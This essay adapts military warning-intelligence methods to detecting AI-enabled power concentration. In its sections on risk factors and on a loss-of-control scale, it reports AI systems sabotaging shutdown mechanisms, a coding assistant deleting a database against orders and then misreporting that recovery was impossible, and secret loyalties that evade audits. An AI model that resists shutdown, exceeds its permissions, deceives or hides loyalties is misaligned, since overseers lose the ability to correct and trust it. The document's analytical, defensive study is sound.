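# Designing early warning indicators for AI-enabled concentration of power

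## What is being warned about, and what a warning system does

AI-enabled power concentration occurs when one actor or a small group uses artificial intelligence to gain power that others can no longer contest or reverse. The actor might be a head of government, a military commander or the chief executive of an AI company. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar knew of only a few dozen people, at a handful of organisations, studying the danger as a problem of its own.

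Warning intelligence is the branch of intelligence work that tries to detect preparations for a hostile act before it happens. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) traces it to the early Cold War, when the memory of Pearl Harbor made American officials fear another attack without a declaration of war. Cynthia Grabo was a US intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980 and first wrote the book as a classified textbook. One of the analysts' main tools was a list of things they would expect to see if an enemy were preparing to attack. An early warning system for power concentration would apply that tool to leaders, including domestic ones.

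### An invented case

A hypothetical country has an elected parliament, independent courts and a competent civil service. Its head of government won office on a promise to cut the cost of administration.

In month one the government buys AI systems to process tax returns and benefit claims, and publishes the contract. The systems work well. By month ten they also draft regulations and plan inspections, and departments have stopped filling vacancies. In month fourteen an order, published among the administrative notices in the official gazette, moves the authority to write the systems' standing instructions from a civil service board to the leader's private office. In month twenty the private office rewrites the instructions so that a directive from the leader outranks a department's legal advice. About a dozen people know about the change. In month twenty-four the national auditor asks for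 the systems' logs and receives a two-page summary. In month thirty the tax authority's systems open investigations into most of the opposition's large donors, and the electoral commission's systems reject a third of opposition candidates on technical grounds. A court orders both bodies to stop, but few of the officials who would have carried out the order still work there, and the systems continue as before.

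Outsiders could have seen much of this, but most of it had an innocent explanation. The contract was public from the start, and honest governments sign such contracts too. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a figure of 64% of US federal employees using AI daily or several times a week. The vacancies would have shown up in payroll statistics some months late, and would have looked like the savings voters had asked for. The gazette notice is a better sign, because a government can run a cheaper tax office without giving the leader's staff control of its instructions. A minister could still defend the move as democratic accountability. The change in month twenty comes close to proof, but only insiders could see it. By month thirty everybody can see what is happening, but the bodies that might have reversed it have lost the staff they would have needed to do so.

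### What counts as AI-enabled power concentration

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs (2026) give a three-part definition. First, AI must enable a single actor or a small group to acquire power, which they define, following the sociologist Max Weber, as the ability to get the outcomes one wants even when others resist. Second, the actor or group must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people. Third, the disempowerment must become entrenched in a self-reinforcing order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

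In the invented country, the leader has largely met the first condition by month twenty and has begun to meet the second by month thirty. It is unclear whether the third has been met, because parliament may still control the army's budget and the army may still consist of people. Stead and Hobbs use "extreme risk" to mean lasting disempowerment on a global scale, so one country alone would not qualify. Hadshar likewise treats the seizure of a single government as a possible step, perhaps with a long way still to go.

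This definition describes a finished state, and a warning is useless once nobody can contest an order. A warning system therefore has to react while the actor is still acquiring power. This is difficult because an attempt at that stage can look very much like ordinary success in politics or business.

Even extreme market dominance does not meet the definition by itself. Stead and Hobbs report that NVIDIA's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These positions give the companies a lot of bargaining power, but competitors, regulators and courts can still challenge them. Hadshar notes that no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP. Monopolies and repressive regimes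 can still do severe harm well below the definition's threshold.

In an AI takeover, AI systems pursue goals of their own and take power from everybody, including the people who built them, whereas in power concentration a person or small group directs the AI. Preventing one does not prevent the other. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that a world dependent on AI for its defence would be extremely precarious even if no system had goals of its own. The two can also occur together. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers the possibility that a leader seizes power using AI systems that only pretend to obey, then loses it to them. The early months of such a coup would probably look the same from outside as those of a plot directed only by humans.

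### Three risk factors

In a study, the research organisation Forethought identifies three ways AI would raise the risk of a coup if it outperformed the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

One danger is a workforce of AI systems loyal to a single leader. Dictators today depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may stall or refuse. A leader who replaces them with obedient AI systems no longer has to persuade anyone. This could happen without any plan to seize power. Leaders like tools that do as they say, governments can rush purchases during a war, and engineers will find it hard to specify what a system should do when lawful authorities disagree. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when they conflict.

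Another is secret loyalty, a hidden disposition built into an AI system to serve one person or group while behaving normally and passing its tests. Forethought thinks the greatest risk comes from the leaders of AI companies. Companies may come to rely on AI systems to build the next generation, so a system with a secret loyalty could pass it on to later systems, including one used by a customer such as an army. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish this from a political slant, which standard tests find fairly easily, and from a basic backdoor, which activates harmful behaviour when a trigger phrase appears. A sophisticated secret loyalty needs no trigger, and they judged that existing models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for it. Cruder versions are already possible. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built small test models with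 a narrow secret loyalty, which black-box audits rarely found.

The remaining factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. If many actors have comparable AI, they can keep one another in check. The gap between companies was still small in June 2026, when Cotra put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of each other. The gap inside a single company or government is harder for outsiders to judge. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and a chief executive or head of state may be able to demand access that nobody else has.

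These factors reinforce one another. A chief executive with an obedient AI workforce could order it to plant secret loyalties without any employee knowing, and exclusive access to the best systems would make an outside auditor less likely to find the loyalties. The leader in the invented country relied on an openly loyal workforce, which is the easiest of the three factors to see.

### Fewer accomplices, fewer signs

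Coups have traditionally needed many people, whose involvement leaves traces. A plotter has to sound out officers, promise rewards and find out which units will stay in barracks. Some officers refuse, and some report the approach. According to Forethought, military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have also had to keep a ruling coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials on their side. Company leaders have had to do the same with boards and senior executives. Any of these people might obstruct a plot or provide warning of it.

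Suppose each person a plotter approaches has a 5% chance of reporting the plot, independently of the others. If the plot needs a hundred people, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. If it needs five, the chance is about 77%. The 5% is invented, and real plotters choose people they trust, so the calculation shows only that a plot is less likely to be reported when it needs fewer people.

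Once AI systems have replaced officials, the remaining evidence is mostly administrative and physical: contracts, computing capacity, changed instructions and falling headcounts. Some of the evidence will be an absence, such as the end of objections from a department whose staff have been replaced. Warning analysts know this problem, and the foreword to Grabo's book includes "an absence of something" among the usual first signs of trouble. The replacement itself, however, may provoke visible opposition. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officials resign and the media protest when the president automates the executive branch. If that is realistic, human sources will be most useful during the replacement, and a system that watches only for the coup itself will be too late to use them.

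### Sudden seizure and slow erosion

Power can change hands overnight or over a decade. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, in which military or other elites used or threatened force. Coups have since become less common, and concern has grown about backsliding, where a head of state works within the political system to remove the checks on their power. In an executive takeover, a lawful leader removes those checks, either suddenly or gradually; the invented case is one example.

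AI widens the range of speeds at which power can be concentrated, at both ends. According to Stead and Hobbs, an actor could gain control of AI capabilities instantaneously by hacking systems or assigning them new loyalties. At the slow end, Hadshar imagines a company called Apex AI that takes an early lead in 2029. When the US government puts all national AI development under one council, Apex secures three of its nine seats and supplies its security systems and AI advisers. By 2035, executives at Apex and one other company could seize the council outright. They don't need to, because their AI systems draft most of the proposals and filter what the other members read, so there is never a coup to report.

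Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of human influence that nobody has to plan. Companies and governments replace people with more competitive AI, states come to live on taxes from AI profits and have less reason to represent their citizens, and each change makes the others harder to resist. The economy might appear to thrive throughout. Much of the power passes to AI systems rather than to a few people, so this scenario falls partly outside the definition above, but a population weakened in this way would also be easier for a small group to dominate. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a similar one, and identifies their shared assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption may not hold, because mass unemployment could cause enough unrest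 to interrupt the progress and turn the slow decline into an open crisis, which would be easier to notice.

Sudden and slow concentration call for different warnings. Ikani's *Beyond the binary* (2025) distinguishes strategic warning, that a threat requiring action is emerging, from tactical warning, which covers the timing, method, perpetrators and targets of a particular event. Tactical warning would be desirable for a sudden seizure, but it may come too late to use if an automated force can move within hours. In that case, the useful warning is the earlier, strategic one that a single person now controls enough of the force to try. Slow erosion leaves years to act but offers no event to predict. The people monitoring it have to decide beforehand how much change is too much, because each step will look like a small change from the last, and they cannot count on finding evidence of intent.

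Hadshar reports that experts disagree about which danger matters most: deliberate power grabs, economic forces or the erosion of people's ability to understand events. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), roughly estimates that most of the risk comes from routes that involve a head of government.

### The vocabulary of warning

To introduce the terms, suppose the owner of a small shop suspects that an assistant may be taking money from the till, and asks the bookkeeper to watch for signs of theft.

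| Term | Meaning | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | An observable event or condition, named in advance, that one would expect if an attempt were under way | A refund with no customer at the counter |
| Indication | Evidence that an indicator has in fact occurred | Tuesday's receipts and camera footage show such a refund |
| Warning | A judgment that a threat is developing, delivered to someone able to act on it | The bookkeeper tells the owner that somebody is probably stealing |
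| Lead time | The time between a usable warning and the point at which action would be too late | The six weeks before the shop can no longer pay its rent |
| Base rate | How often an event happens in a comparable group of cases, before one considers any particular evidence | The share of assistants in similar shops who steal in a given year |
| False alarm | A warning of an attempt that was not under way | The refunds corrected pricing errors, and the owner has accused an honest assistant |
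| Missed warning | An attempt that took place without a usable warning | The owner learns of the theft from the annual accounts |

Indicators need to be named in advance because a bookkeeper who suspects one assistant and then goes through that person's shifts will find something odd, as they would in anybody's shifts. Indicators can be artifacts or behaviours (Kritz, 2024). In the invented country, the rewritten instructions are an artifact, and the refusal to give the auditor the logs is a behaviour.

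### From threat to action

In a warning system, people observe indicators of a threat and judge whether to act. Its designers start with the threat, which here is a head of government gaining control of the state that no court or parliament can undo. They work backwards through the steps the leader would need to take and choose indicators of those steps. For example, one indicator could be that control over the instructions given to the government's AI systems moves to the leader's own office. Someone must then be in a position to observe that change, such as a parliamentary clerk who reads the gazette or an engineer at the supplier.

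The next step is judgment, where even professionals with shared training disagree. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, a US Army War College article, recounts a planning session at which officers tried to define an unmistakable indicator of an impending conflict. Each officer offered a definition that the others contested, and after more than 90 minutes the argument was getting more bitter. The officers were discussing foreign armies, and a transfer of authority between two government offices is much more ambiguous.

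The judgment must then reach someone who can act. Ikani assesses the analysis, its communication and the receptiveness of decision-makers separately, and treats success on each as a matter of degree, so an accurate and timely analysis may still achieve little. Grabo wrote that "warning does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker". Even then the policymaker may not believe it. She recalls a meeting where someone mentioned that the analysts who worked with indicators had foreseen North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, and then China's entry into the war. A newcomer replied that they could hardly have done their job well, since nobody had believed them. The invented country has a further obstacle, because the person who would normally receive a warning about a threat to the state is the head of government.

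## How intelligence analysts build an indicator list

American intelligence agencies began writing indicator lists around 1948 to warn of a Soviet attack. From 1950 to 1975, an interagency body called the Watch Committee judged whether an attack was coming. It relied on a staff called the National Indications Center, where Grabo was a senior researcher and writer. The earliest lists treated the communist world as one enemy. During the 1950s, analysts added lists for trouble spots such as Berlin and the Taiwan Strait, and after the Soviet Union and China fell out, they wrote a separate list for each country.

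Warning intelligence still lacks a settled theory. In *The Warning Renaissance*, Proctor (2024) found little agreement among American intelligence officers on how to define warning, and proposed dividing the work into four functions. Exploratory warning looks for threats nobody has identified yet, transition warning monitors a known threat closely, dynamic warning supports decisions during a crisis, and explicit warning delivers the message. An indicator list mainly serves transition warning, because it can show that a threat someone has already imagined is getting closer but is little help against one nobody has thought of.

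### Drawing up the list

Grabo's book repeatedly discusses the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia. A reforming communist government in Prague had alarmed Soviet leaders, and on the night of 20 August the Soviet Union and its allies sent in their armies.

An analyst starts with a hypothesis, which in this case would have been that the Soviet Union was preparing to invade. The hypothesis has to be specific, and a small error in it can have serious consequences. In the summer of 1961, the evidence suggested that East Germany would stop its citizens fleeing to the West by closing the border around Berlin. On 13 August it closed the border through the middle of the city instead. Grabo usually blamed analysts for disbelieving their indications, but she thought the ones available in 1961 had pointed to the wrong border.

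Analysts next work out what the adversary would have to do. Any army about to attack must at least supply its troops, move or alert them, and order them forward. Beyond that minimum, analysts draw on historical precedent, the adversary's military doctrine and its behaviour in recent crises. Grabo put great value on recent crises, especially those that had ended in fighting, because otherwise nobody could be sure which measures had been real preparations. A list for AI-enabled power concentration has to rest on logic and on older coups and takeovers, because presidents and chief executives do not publish a doctrine for seizing power and there is no completed AI-enabled case to study.

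Analysts then turn each step into something a person could observe. "Mobilization of manpower" is too vague to look for, so they might break it into a dozen or more specific actions. Some of the best items come from published rules. If a country's law lets the army recall reservists for at most three months in peacetime, and the army keeps them longer, the government may have passed a secret wartime decree. An outsider can spot the longer service with only the text of the law and word from a few families that their sons are still away.

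Collectors also have to be told to look for the indicators. Grabo wrote that this worked badly. Every collector in the field was supposed to have the list, but in practice it sat in the safe with other documents, and some collectors never received it. They needed short instructions about what to look for in their own city, and relief from routine requests while they looked. She also advised keeping items on the list that collectors would probably miss, since they might get lucky.

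Indicator lists go out of date. Analysts once sorted items into long-range, intermediate and short-range preparations, but most lists dropped the distinction because real preparations did not follow that timetable. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia had reached its border in early May and waited there for more than three months, whereas in Hungary in 1956 the Soviet army made all its preparations within days. Grabo describes analysts revising their lists after a crisis or when they learned more about the adversary. A list concerned with AI also needs regular review, perhaps every six months, because the technology can make an item obsolete without a crisis that would prompt a revision.

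### Recording what has not happened

The absence of an expected step is also evidence, provided somebody has checked. If an army preparing to attack would need field hospitals, and reliable observers have visited the likely sites and found none, an attack is less likely. If nobody has visited, the analyst has learned nothing. Grabo warned that many entries that look negative belong in a "no information" column. She disliked the phrase "we have no evidence that" when there was little chance of getting evidence, and wanted collectors to report which areas they had covered as well as what they had found.

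The mistake is easy to make because it usually has no consequences. Grabo estimated that the situation is fairly normal about 95% of the time, so an office that reported "situation normal" every day would nearly always be right, even if it received no information. Its readers would come to believe, wrongly, that it could recognise an abnormal day.

Analysts must also decide how much proof they need before recording that an indicator has occurred. In July 1950, soon after the Korean War began, reports arrived that Chinese troops were moving north towards Manchuria, on the Korean border. The specialists who kept the official record of foreign armies would not add a unit to the map until they could identify it. They accepted the first large increase in Manchuria only around 1 October, and Grabo estimated that their rules delayed warning of the build-up by at least six weeks. China's main offensive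 began in late November. She recommended that both the analysts tracking indicators and these specialists report, so that a senior official would hear that a large movement was probably under way and that nobody could yet identify the units.

Grabo recommended keeping a chronology, with each event entered under the date it happened instead of the date the report came in. Decisions taken at the same time then appear next to each other, even if news of one arrived months late. Grabo acknowledged that a chronology can also make unrelated events look connected. This problem matters much more when the events concern a domestic politician.

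### Trucks at harvest time

Analysts should choose indicators that the plan they are watching for requires and that are rare otherwise. An indicator should also be visible to outsiders, appear early enough to be useful, and be hard to fake. All five criteria appear in Grabo's discussion of military indicators, though she does not present them as a checklist. An episode from the summer of 1968 illustrates them well, when the Soviet Union took trucks and drivers away from civilian work at the height of the harvest to carry supplies to forward bases.

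The Soviet army did not keep enough transport in peacetime to support a large force abroad, and its mobilisation plans relied on civilian vehicles, including farm trucks. Collecting those trucks was a necessary step, and necessary steps are especially useful indicators because their absence is also evidence. If the trucks were still on the farms, the army was probably not ready to deploy.

Requisitioning on this scale was also rare, whereas Soviet forces regularly held exercises in eastern Europe, and troops near a border might have been there to put pressure on the government in Prague. Grabo thought the supply effort looked nothing like an exercise and had no conceivable purpose except an invasion. The timing strengthened the evidence, since an exercise could have waited until after the harvest.

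Outsiders could observe the effects because trucks travel on public roads and civilians notice when they disappear. Reports of requisitioned trucks and missing rail cars reached Western intelligence. By contrast, the United States did not detect the call-up of Soviet reservists for the units that went to the border in May.

The reports came in the last week of July, about three weeks before the invasion. That was early enough for a government to prepare a response, unless it needed months to raise an army.

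Finally, the step was unlikely to be a bluff, because a government can frighten a neighbour with speeches and troop movements without risking its own harvest. The Soviet Union tried to disguise the activity by calling much of it an exercise, but the trucks were still missing from the farms.

Few indicators meet all the tests, partly because those that do well on one often do badly on another. A submarine-building programme gives early warning, but a country may build submarines for decades without using them. An order to attack is nearly conclusive, but it comes last and outsiders seldom see it. Hostile propaganda is easy to observe, but North Korea denounced the United States so constantly that analysts could learn nothing from it about the country's plans for any particular month.

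American intelligence judged that the Soviet forces were ready at the beginning of August. Even with the evidence from the trucks, analysts became less concerned when nothing happened in the next few days. They treated the delay as a sign of hesitation, but the supply build-up was still going on, and the army may simply have been waiting for its supplies.

### Capability and intention

An old military rule is that intelligence should estimate what an enemy can do, not what it intends to do. This is good advice for a field commander, who could lose an army by guessing its intentions wrong, but Grabo thought it was poor advice for a government, which wants to know what will happen.

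Grabo argued that capabilities are also hard to measure. In the 1950s the United States greatly overestimated Soviet missile forces while underestimating Soviet ground forces, quite likely by a third or more. She also argued that intentions are often easier to read than people claim. In the spring of 1944 German commanders could see an enormous Allied force gathering in England, and it would have been absurd for them to conclude that its purpose was unknowable. States do not ordinarily pay for such a build-up unless they expect to use it, so an unusual growth in capability is often the best single sign of intention. The intention may be conditional. Grabo thought the United States would probably have attacked the Soviet missile bases in Cuba in 1962 if Moscow had not agreed to remove the missiles.

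This reasoning works less well for AI. Massed divisions are expensive and have few peaceful uses, but automating a tax office saves a government money whether or not its leader has any further ambition. The capability to control the state can build up as a by-product of ordinary savings. The evidence of intention therefore lies in whatever the stated purpose does not explain, such as the private office's control of the instructions in the invented country.

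Capability deserves attention even when there is no sign of intention. An honest leader can leave an obedient administration to a dishonest successor, and by then the years of build-up that might have given warning will be over.

### Why a count is not a probability

The number of items on the list that have occurred is a poor measure of danger. Grabo wrote that ticking off items "has never produced warning, and it never will". Even in a major crisis, only a small share of the items on a long list occur, and collectors see only a fraction of those.

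Suppose a list has 100 items. Preparations for a real war set off 20 of them, and collectors see eight. A large exercise sets off 15, and collectors see six. The totals are almost the same, and they don't translate into an 8% or 6% chance of war. The cases differ in which items occurred. If the eight include trucks taken from the harvest and the six are all troop movements on a training ground, the first case is far more worrying.

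Totals also depend on how analysts divide the list into entries. If they split mobilisation into twelve entries and propaganda into two, one call-up of reservists can produce a higher score than a complete change in the official line. A single decision may cause all twelve mobilisation entries, so they are not independent evidence. The score can also rise simply because a bigger budget lets the team search harder and find more.

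Grabo's alternative was to ask how often each item had occurred in peacetime, including during crises that ended without a war. A few nearly unique items could then count for more than dozens of common ones. Analysts can express the weight of each item as a likelihood ratio and test the evidence against several competing hypotheses at once. Grabo favoured any procedure, mathematical or not, that made people look at every item and say what it meant.

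### A warning scale for AI systems

In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) applied this military method to AI, using it to monitor the danger that an AI system will escape its operators' control. Their employer, the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, held four closed meetings between April and October 2025 with people from leading AI companies, safety research organisations, universities and policy groups. It also interviewed experts and ran two crisis simulations.

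The framework has seven indicators:

- Scheming: the system secretly pursues goals its operators did not intend while appearing to comply.
- Manipulation: it finds and exploits vulnerable people or weak oversight.
- Deception: it systematically creates false beliefs, by misstatement or omission.
- Self-preservation: it tries to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement.
- Unauthorised resource acquisition: it obtains access, permissions or help beyond what its operators allowed.
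- Goal misgeneralisation: it learns a goal that works in training but causes failure or harm in new situations.
- Model and behaviour drift: its safe behaviour gradually deteriorates after release.

The paper cites documented cases for each indicator. In one Palisade Research experiment, for example, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. The paper then defines a scale of severity.

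| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, Baseline | No indications in research, testing or ordinary use |
| 1, Low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, Medium | Isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, High | Several incidents with a consistent pattern, two or more indicators together, or signs that the behaviour is growing |
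| 4, Severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, Emergency | Control has broken down, corrective measures do not work and harm is occurring at scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say which level applies today, and their leading example shows how hard that would be to decide. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database after being explicitly told to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely said that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call the event isolated and quickly contained, which suggests Level 2. But they also find deception, self-preservation and scheming in it, and it involved concealment and measurable harm. All five appear under Level 4, and the wording does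 not make clear whether a case must meet all the conditions or only some.

Much of the trouble comes from counting the same act more than once. Concealing an error, for example, can qualify as deception, self-preservation and scheming. Some of the evidence is also too common to be a good warning sign. The paper counts insecure computer code as a case of goal misgeneralisation, citing a study that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of the AI-generated code it examined. Human programmers write insecure code too, so an indicator list that includes it will always show a warning.

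### Watching people instead of machines

Parts of the framework would carry over to power concentration. It separates indicators from indications, and its levels are meant to let engineers and executives agree on a response before an incident, when nobody yet has a decision to defend. Its working group included people from the companies that build the systems, who know which behaviours are technically possible. A group studying power concentration would need similar knowledge of how ministries, armies and boardrooms work.

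Most of the seven indicators are the wrong ones for detecting concentration of power, because they describe AI systems that depart from their operators' wishes. The tax systems in the invented country followed their instructions at every stage, so the scale could have stayed at Level 0 while the leader took over the state. The main exception is a secret loyalty. It would look like scheming or deception to a customer who did not know about it, so tests for those behaviours might find it.

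Counting incidents is also a poor way to track concentration of power, which may involve no incidents. A leader can gain control through a few lawful orders, each issued once, and the danger grows with their combined effect. A more suitable scale would measure how much power the courts, the legislature and the civil service still have to reverse those orders. Researchers also cannot repeat a president's term under test conditions, as they can repeat a shutdown trial on the same AI model.

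Some analysts have tried to build lists around people. *Indications and Warning Methodology for Strategic Intelligence* (Kimmelman, 2017), a thesis by a New York police lieutenant, adapts ideas from US Army Special Operations Command for homeland security. It proposes examining a person's motive, conditions, opportunity, triggers and trajectory, each from social, cultural, physical, informational and psychological angles. This approach is useful because what a capability implies depends on who holds it. But the suggested signs include increased social media activity and changes in food prices, which are common and have many causes. Motive is also a weak sign among politicians and chief executives, because nearly all of them want power. To find out how rare a sign is, analysts would have to look for it just as carefully among leaders they do not suspect.

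Forethought's research on AI-enabled coups is more relevant. It identifies three risk factors: an AI workforce loyal to one leader, secret loyalties in AI systems, and exclusive access to the strongest systems. These describe what a plotter would want, but they still need to be broken down into observable signs, as Grabo's colleagues did with "mobilization of manpower". For example, an outsider cannot see exclusive access, but an employee could notice that the list of people allowed to use a new model had shrunk to one name.

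Grabo herself would have been doubtful, because she placed coups outside the scope of strategic warning and thought it unfair to blame intelligence agencies for missing acts that one person or a few people had plotted in secret. Her objection applies most strongly to a secret loyalty planted by a single insider, and less to a leader who must first buy AI systems, install them across the government and remove the officials they replace. Those preparations take months and involve many people who have no part in any plot.

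## Why warning failed at Pearl Harbor and before the Yom Kippur War

The United States in 1941 and Israel in 1973 were watching their opponents closely and had excellent secret sources, yet neither was ready when the attack came. If their analysts lacked the decisive evidence, a warning system needs better observers, but if they had it and misread it, more observers may only add to the confusion.

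### What American officials knew in 1941

Japanese aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on the morning of 7 December 1941. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* puts the death toll at more than 2,400. The two countries had argued for years over Japan's conquests in Asia, and by late November American leaders expected war within days.

The Americans' best source was Purple, their name for the cipher machine that protected Japan's most secret diplomatic messages. US Army codebreakers solved it in September 1940. The codebreaking historian David Kahn writes in a HistoryNet article that they could solve most Purple messages within hours, while messages in the better consular codes took about a week to reach readers. Translators were scarce. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *How the Japanese Did It* (2009), Americans translated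 59% of the Purple messages between Tokyo and Washington in the five weeks before the attack, and 16% of those in a lesser diplomatic code. The same article reports that the US Navy had recovered only about 8% of the main Japanese naval code, so the Americans were not reading the admirals' messages.

Officers carried the diplomatic decrypts, code-named Magic, in locked briefcases to a handful of senior officials in Washington, then took them back and burned them. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, and General Walter Short, who commanded the army in Hawaii, did not receive the decrypts, although the navy sent Kimmel summaries of some of them. In 1946 the Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's predecessor, studied the congressional investigation of the attack. Its study, *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor*, shows that two senior admirals in Washington thought Kimmel was receiving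 Magic, and that neither made sure in more than six months. The head of army intelligence had the impression that the navy would keep Short informed, and nobody recorded who had seen which message.

Kimmel and Short still had a good deal of evidence between them. The main items below come from the Central Intelligence Group's study, Kahn's article and the historian Richard Frank's *The Three Missed Tactical Warnings That Could Have Made a Difference* (2021).

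| Date in 1941 | Evidence | Who had it | What they made of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September | Tokyo asks its Honolulu consulate to report ships by area of the harbour | Washington | A sign of thorough Japanese intelligence work |
| From 17 November | American listeners lose track of Japan's aircraft carriers | Kimmel, but not Short | The carriers are probably in home waters |
| 27 November | Washington warns of war | Kimmel and Short, in separate messages | Japan will attack somewhere else |
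| 3–6 December | Japanese diplomats destroy their codes | Washington and Kimmel | Kimmel thinks it of no vital importance and does not tell Short |
| 6 December | The FBI records a telephone call from Honolulu about aircraft, searchlights and ships | Short, but not Kimmel | Nothing to get excited about |
| 7 December, about 6.40 a.m. | An American destroyer sinks a small submarine near the harbour entrance | Fleet headquarters | The duty officer asks for confirmation |
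| 7 December, 7.02 a.m. | Radar detects a large formation of aircraft | Two privates, then a lieutenant | Friendly bombers |

The U.S. Navy's message of 27 November, *Alert Message from Chief of Naval Operations* (1941), began, "This dispatch is to be considered a war warning." It predicted an aggressive move within a few days and listed the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and possibly Borneo as likely targets, but not Hawaii. Short replied to the army's version by saying he was preparing against sabotage, and Frank notes that nobody in Washington challenged him. Short assumed that the navy was flying long-range patrols, while Kimmel assumed that the army had put its radar service, guns and fighters on alert, and neither asked the other.

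At 7.02 the two privates operating the radar saw the largest echo either of them had ever seen, and at about 7.15 they telephoned the army's information centre. The lieutenant who took the call was there only for training. He knew that some American B-17 bombers were due from roughly that direction, assumed the echo came from them, and told nobody else. He knew that only about a dozen were coming, and the privates knew that their echo meant at least 50 aircraft, but neither side mentioned its number. If either had, they would have discovered the mistake.

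The first bombs fell at about 7.55. Frank estimates that a properly run centre could have raised the alarm at least 20 minutes earlier, which was about as long as unready crews needed to man their guns and close the watertight doors. The U.S. Naval Institute article, however, concludes that the Americans could probably have done nothing to change the outcome significantly. Both may be right, because an alert fleet would have lost fewer men but might not have driven off the attack.

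### Were the signals lost or missing?

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter gave the most influential explanation in *Pearl Harbor* (1962). She called evidence that pointed to the attack "signals" and everything else "noise", and argued that the signals were there but officials could not pick them out from a mass of irrelevant material. Some signals were scattered across agencies, some moved slowly through the bureaucracy, and secrecy kept others from the people who needed them. Much of the noise was accurate. Japan really was sending troopships south, so an analyst who concentrated on South-East Asia was following good evidence of a real attack.

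Earlier false alarms made real warnings harder to recognize. The Hoover Institution's *Pearl Harbor and US Intelligence* mentions several about Japanese preparations to attack Pearl Harbor. According to the navy secretary's report, printed in the hearings of the Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack, an admiral received the destroyer's message and wondered whether hostilities had begun, but dismissed the idea because so many submarine reports had come to nothing.

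Officials also judged what was noise by what they already believed. Since 1927, American naval analysts had concluded from Japan's exercises that its main fleet would wait near home for the Americans to come. This was correct until 1941, when Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto proposed the raid on Hawaii and spent nearly nine months persuading the naval staff. The Americans missed the change. When the carriers went silent on the radio in November, analysts remembered similar silences in February and July, when the ships had been near Japan. False radio traffic, designed to sound like carriers in port, seemed to confirm what they expected.

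Prejudice also played a part. In *Pearl Harbor*, an essay for intelligence officers, Northridge blames a stereotype of the Japanese as too backward to do serious harm and too polite to attack. Many Americans believed that Japanese pilots had poor eyesight, although foreign officers had seen Japan's air force perform impressively over China.

Yet officials had imagined the attack. In a January 1941 letter, the navy secretary ranked bombing from the air first among the dangers to Pearl Harbor, and in March two commanders in Hawaii described a surprise air raid in a joint estimate. An army board's report, in ibiblio's *Critical Period*, sets the letter beside the secretary's first remark on reaching Hawaii after the attack, "No one in Washington expected an attack". Listing the danger evidently had not led anyone to expect it. In the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas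 Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that people cannot rise to an occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", by which time it is usually too late.

Kahn rejects Wohlstetter's account, arguing that "there were no true signals". Japan never told its ambassadors about the plan, and never sent the strike force a radio message that mentioned Pearl Harbor. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, even the 700 printed copies of the fleet's main operations order left out the section on Hawaii. Kahn argues that the famous Japanese request to divide the harbour into areas stands out only in hindsight. Between 1 August and 6 December, Americans intercepted 59 messages about ship movements in the Philippines and only 20 about those in Hawaii. The request was unusual, though, and the congressional committee thought Washington should have sent it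 to Kimmel. It was reason enough to ask Hawaii about its patrols, though not to predict an attack.

A third possibility, between lost signals and missing ones, is that the signals had been collected but not yet read. In *A New View of Pearl Harbor*, Parker examined intercepted Japanese naval messages that the Americans could not read until later. He concluded that analysts might have predicted the attack if they had decrypted and translated the messages in time. Kahn thinks this is hindsight too. If Parker is right, however, the United States lacked codebreakers and translators more than intercepts.

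The political scientist Erik Dahl agrees with Kahn about the missing evidence but focuses more on what makes leaders act. His *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) compares failures with successes and finds that success required precise, tactical intelligence and leaders willing to listen to it. Dahl contrasts Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, when codebreakers worked out Japan's next target. *Pearl Harbor and Midway* (2016) gives much of the credit to an intelligence officer who convinced Admiral Chester Nimitz, Kimmel's successor, that he could trust the analysis. A review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* objects that Dahl overlooks a difference between his military and terrorist cases: military commanders are used to acting under uncertainty. Judges and members of parliament, who would have to respond to a domestic power grab, are much less used to it.

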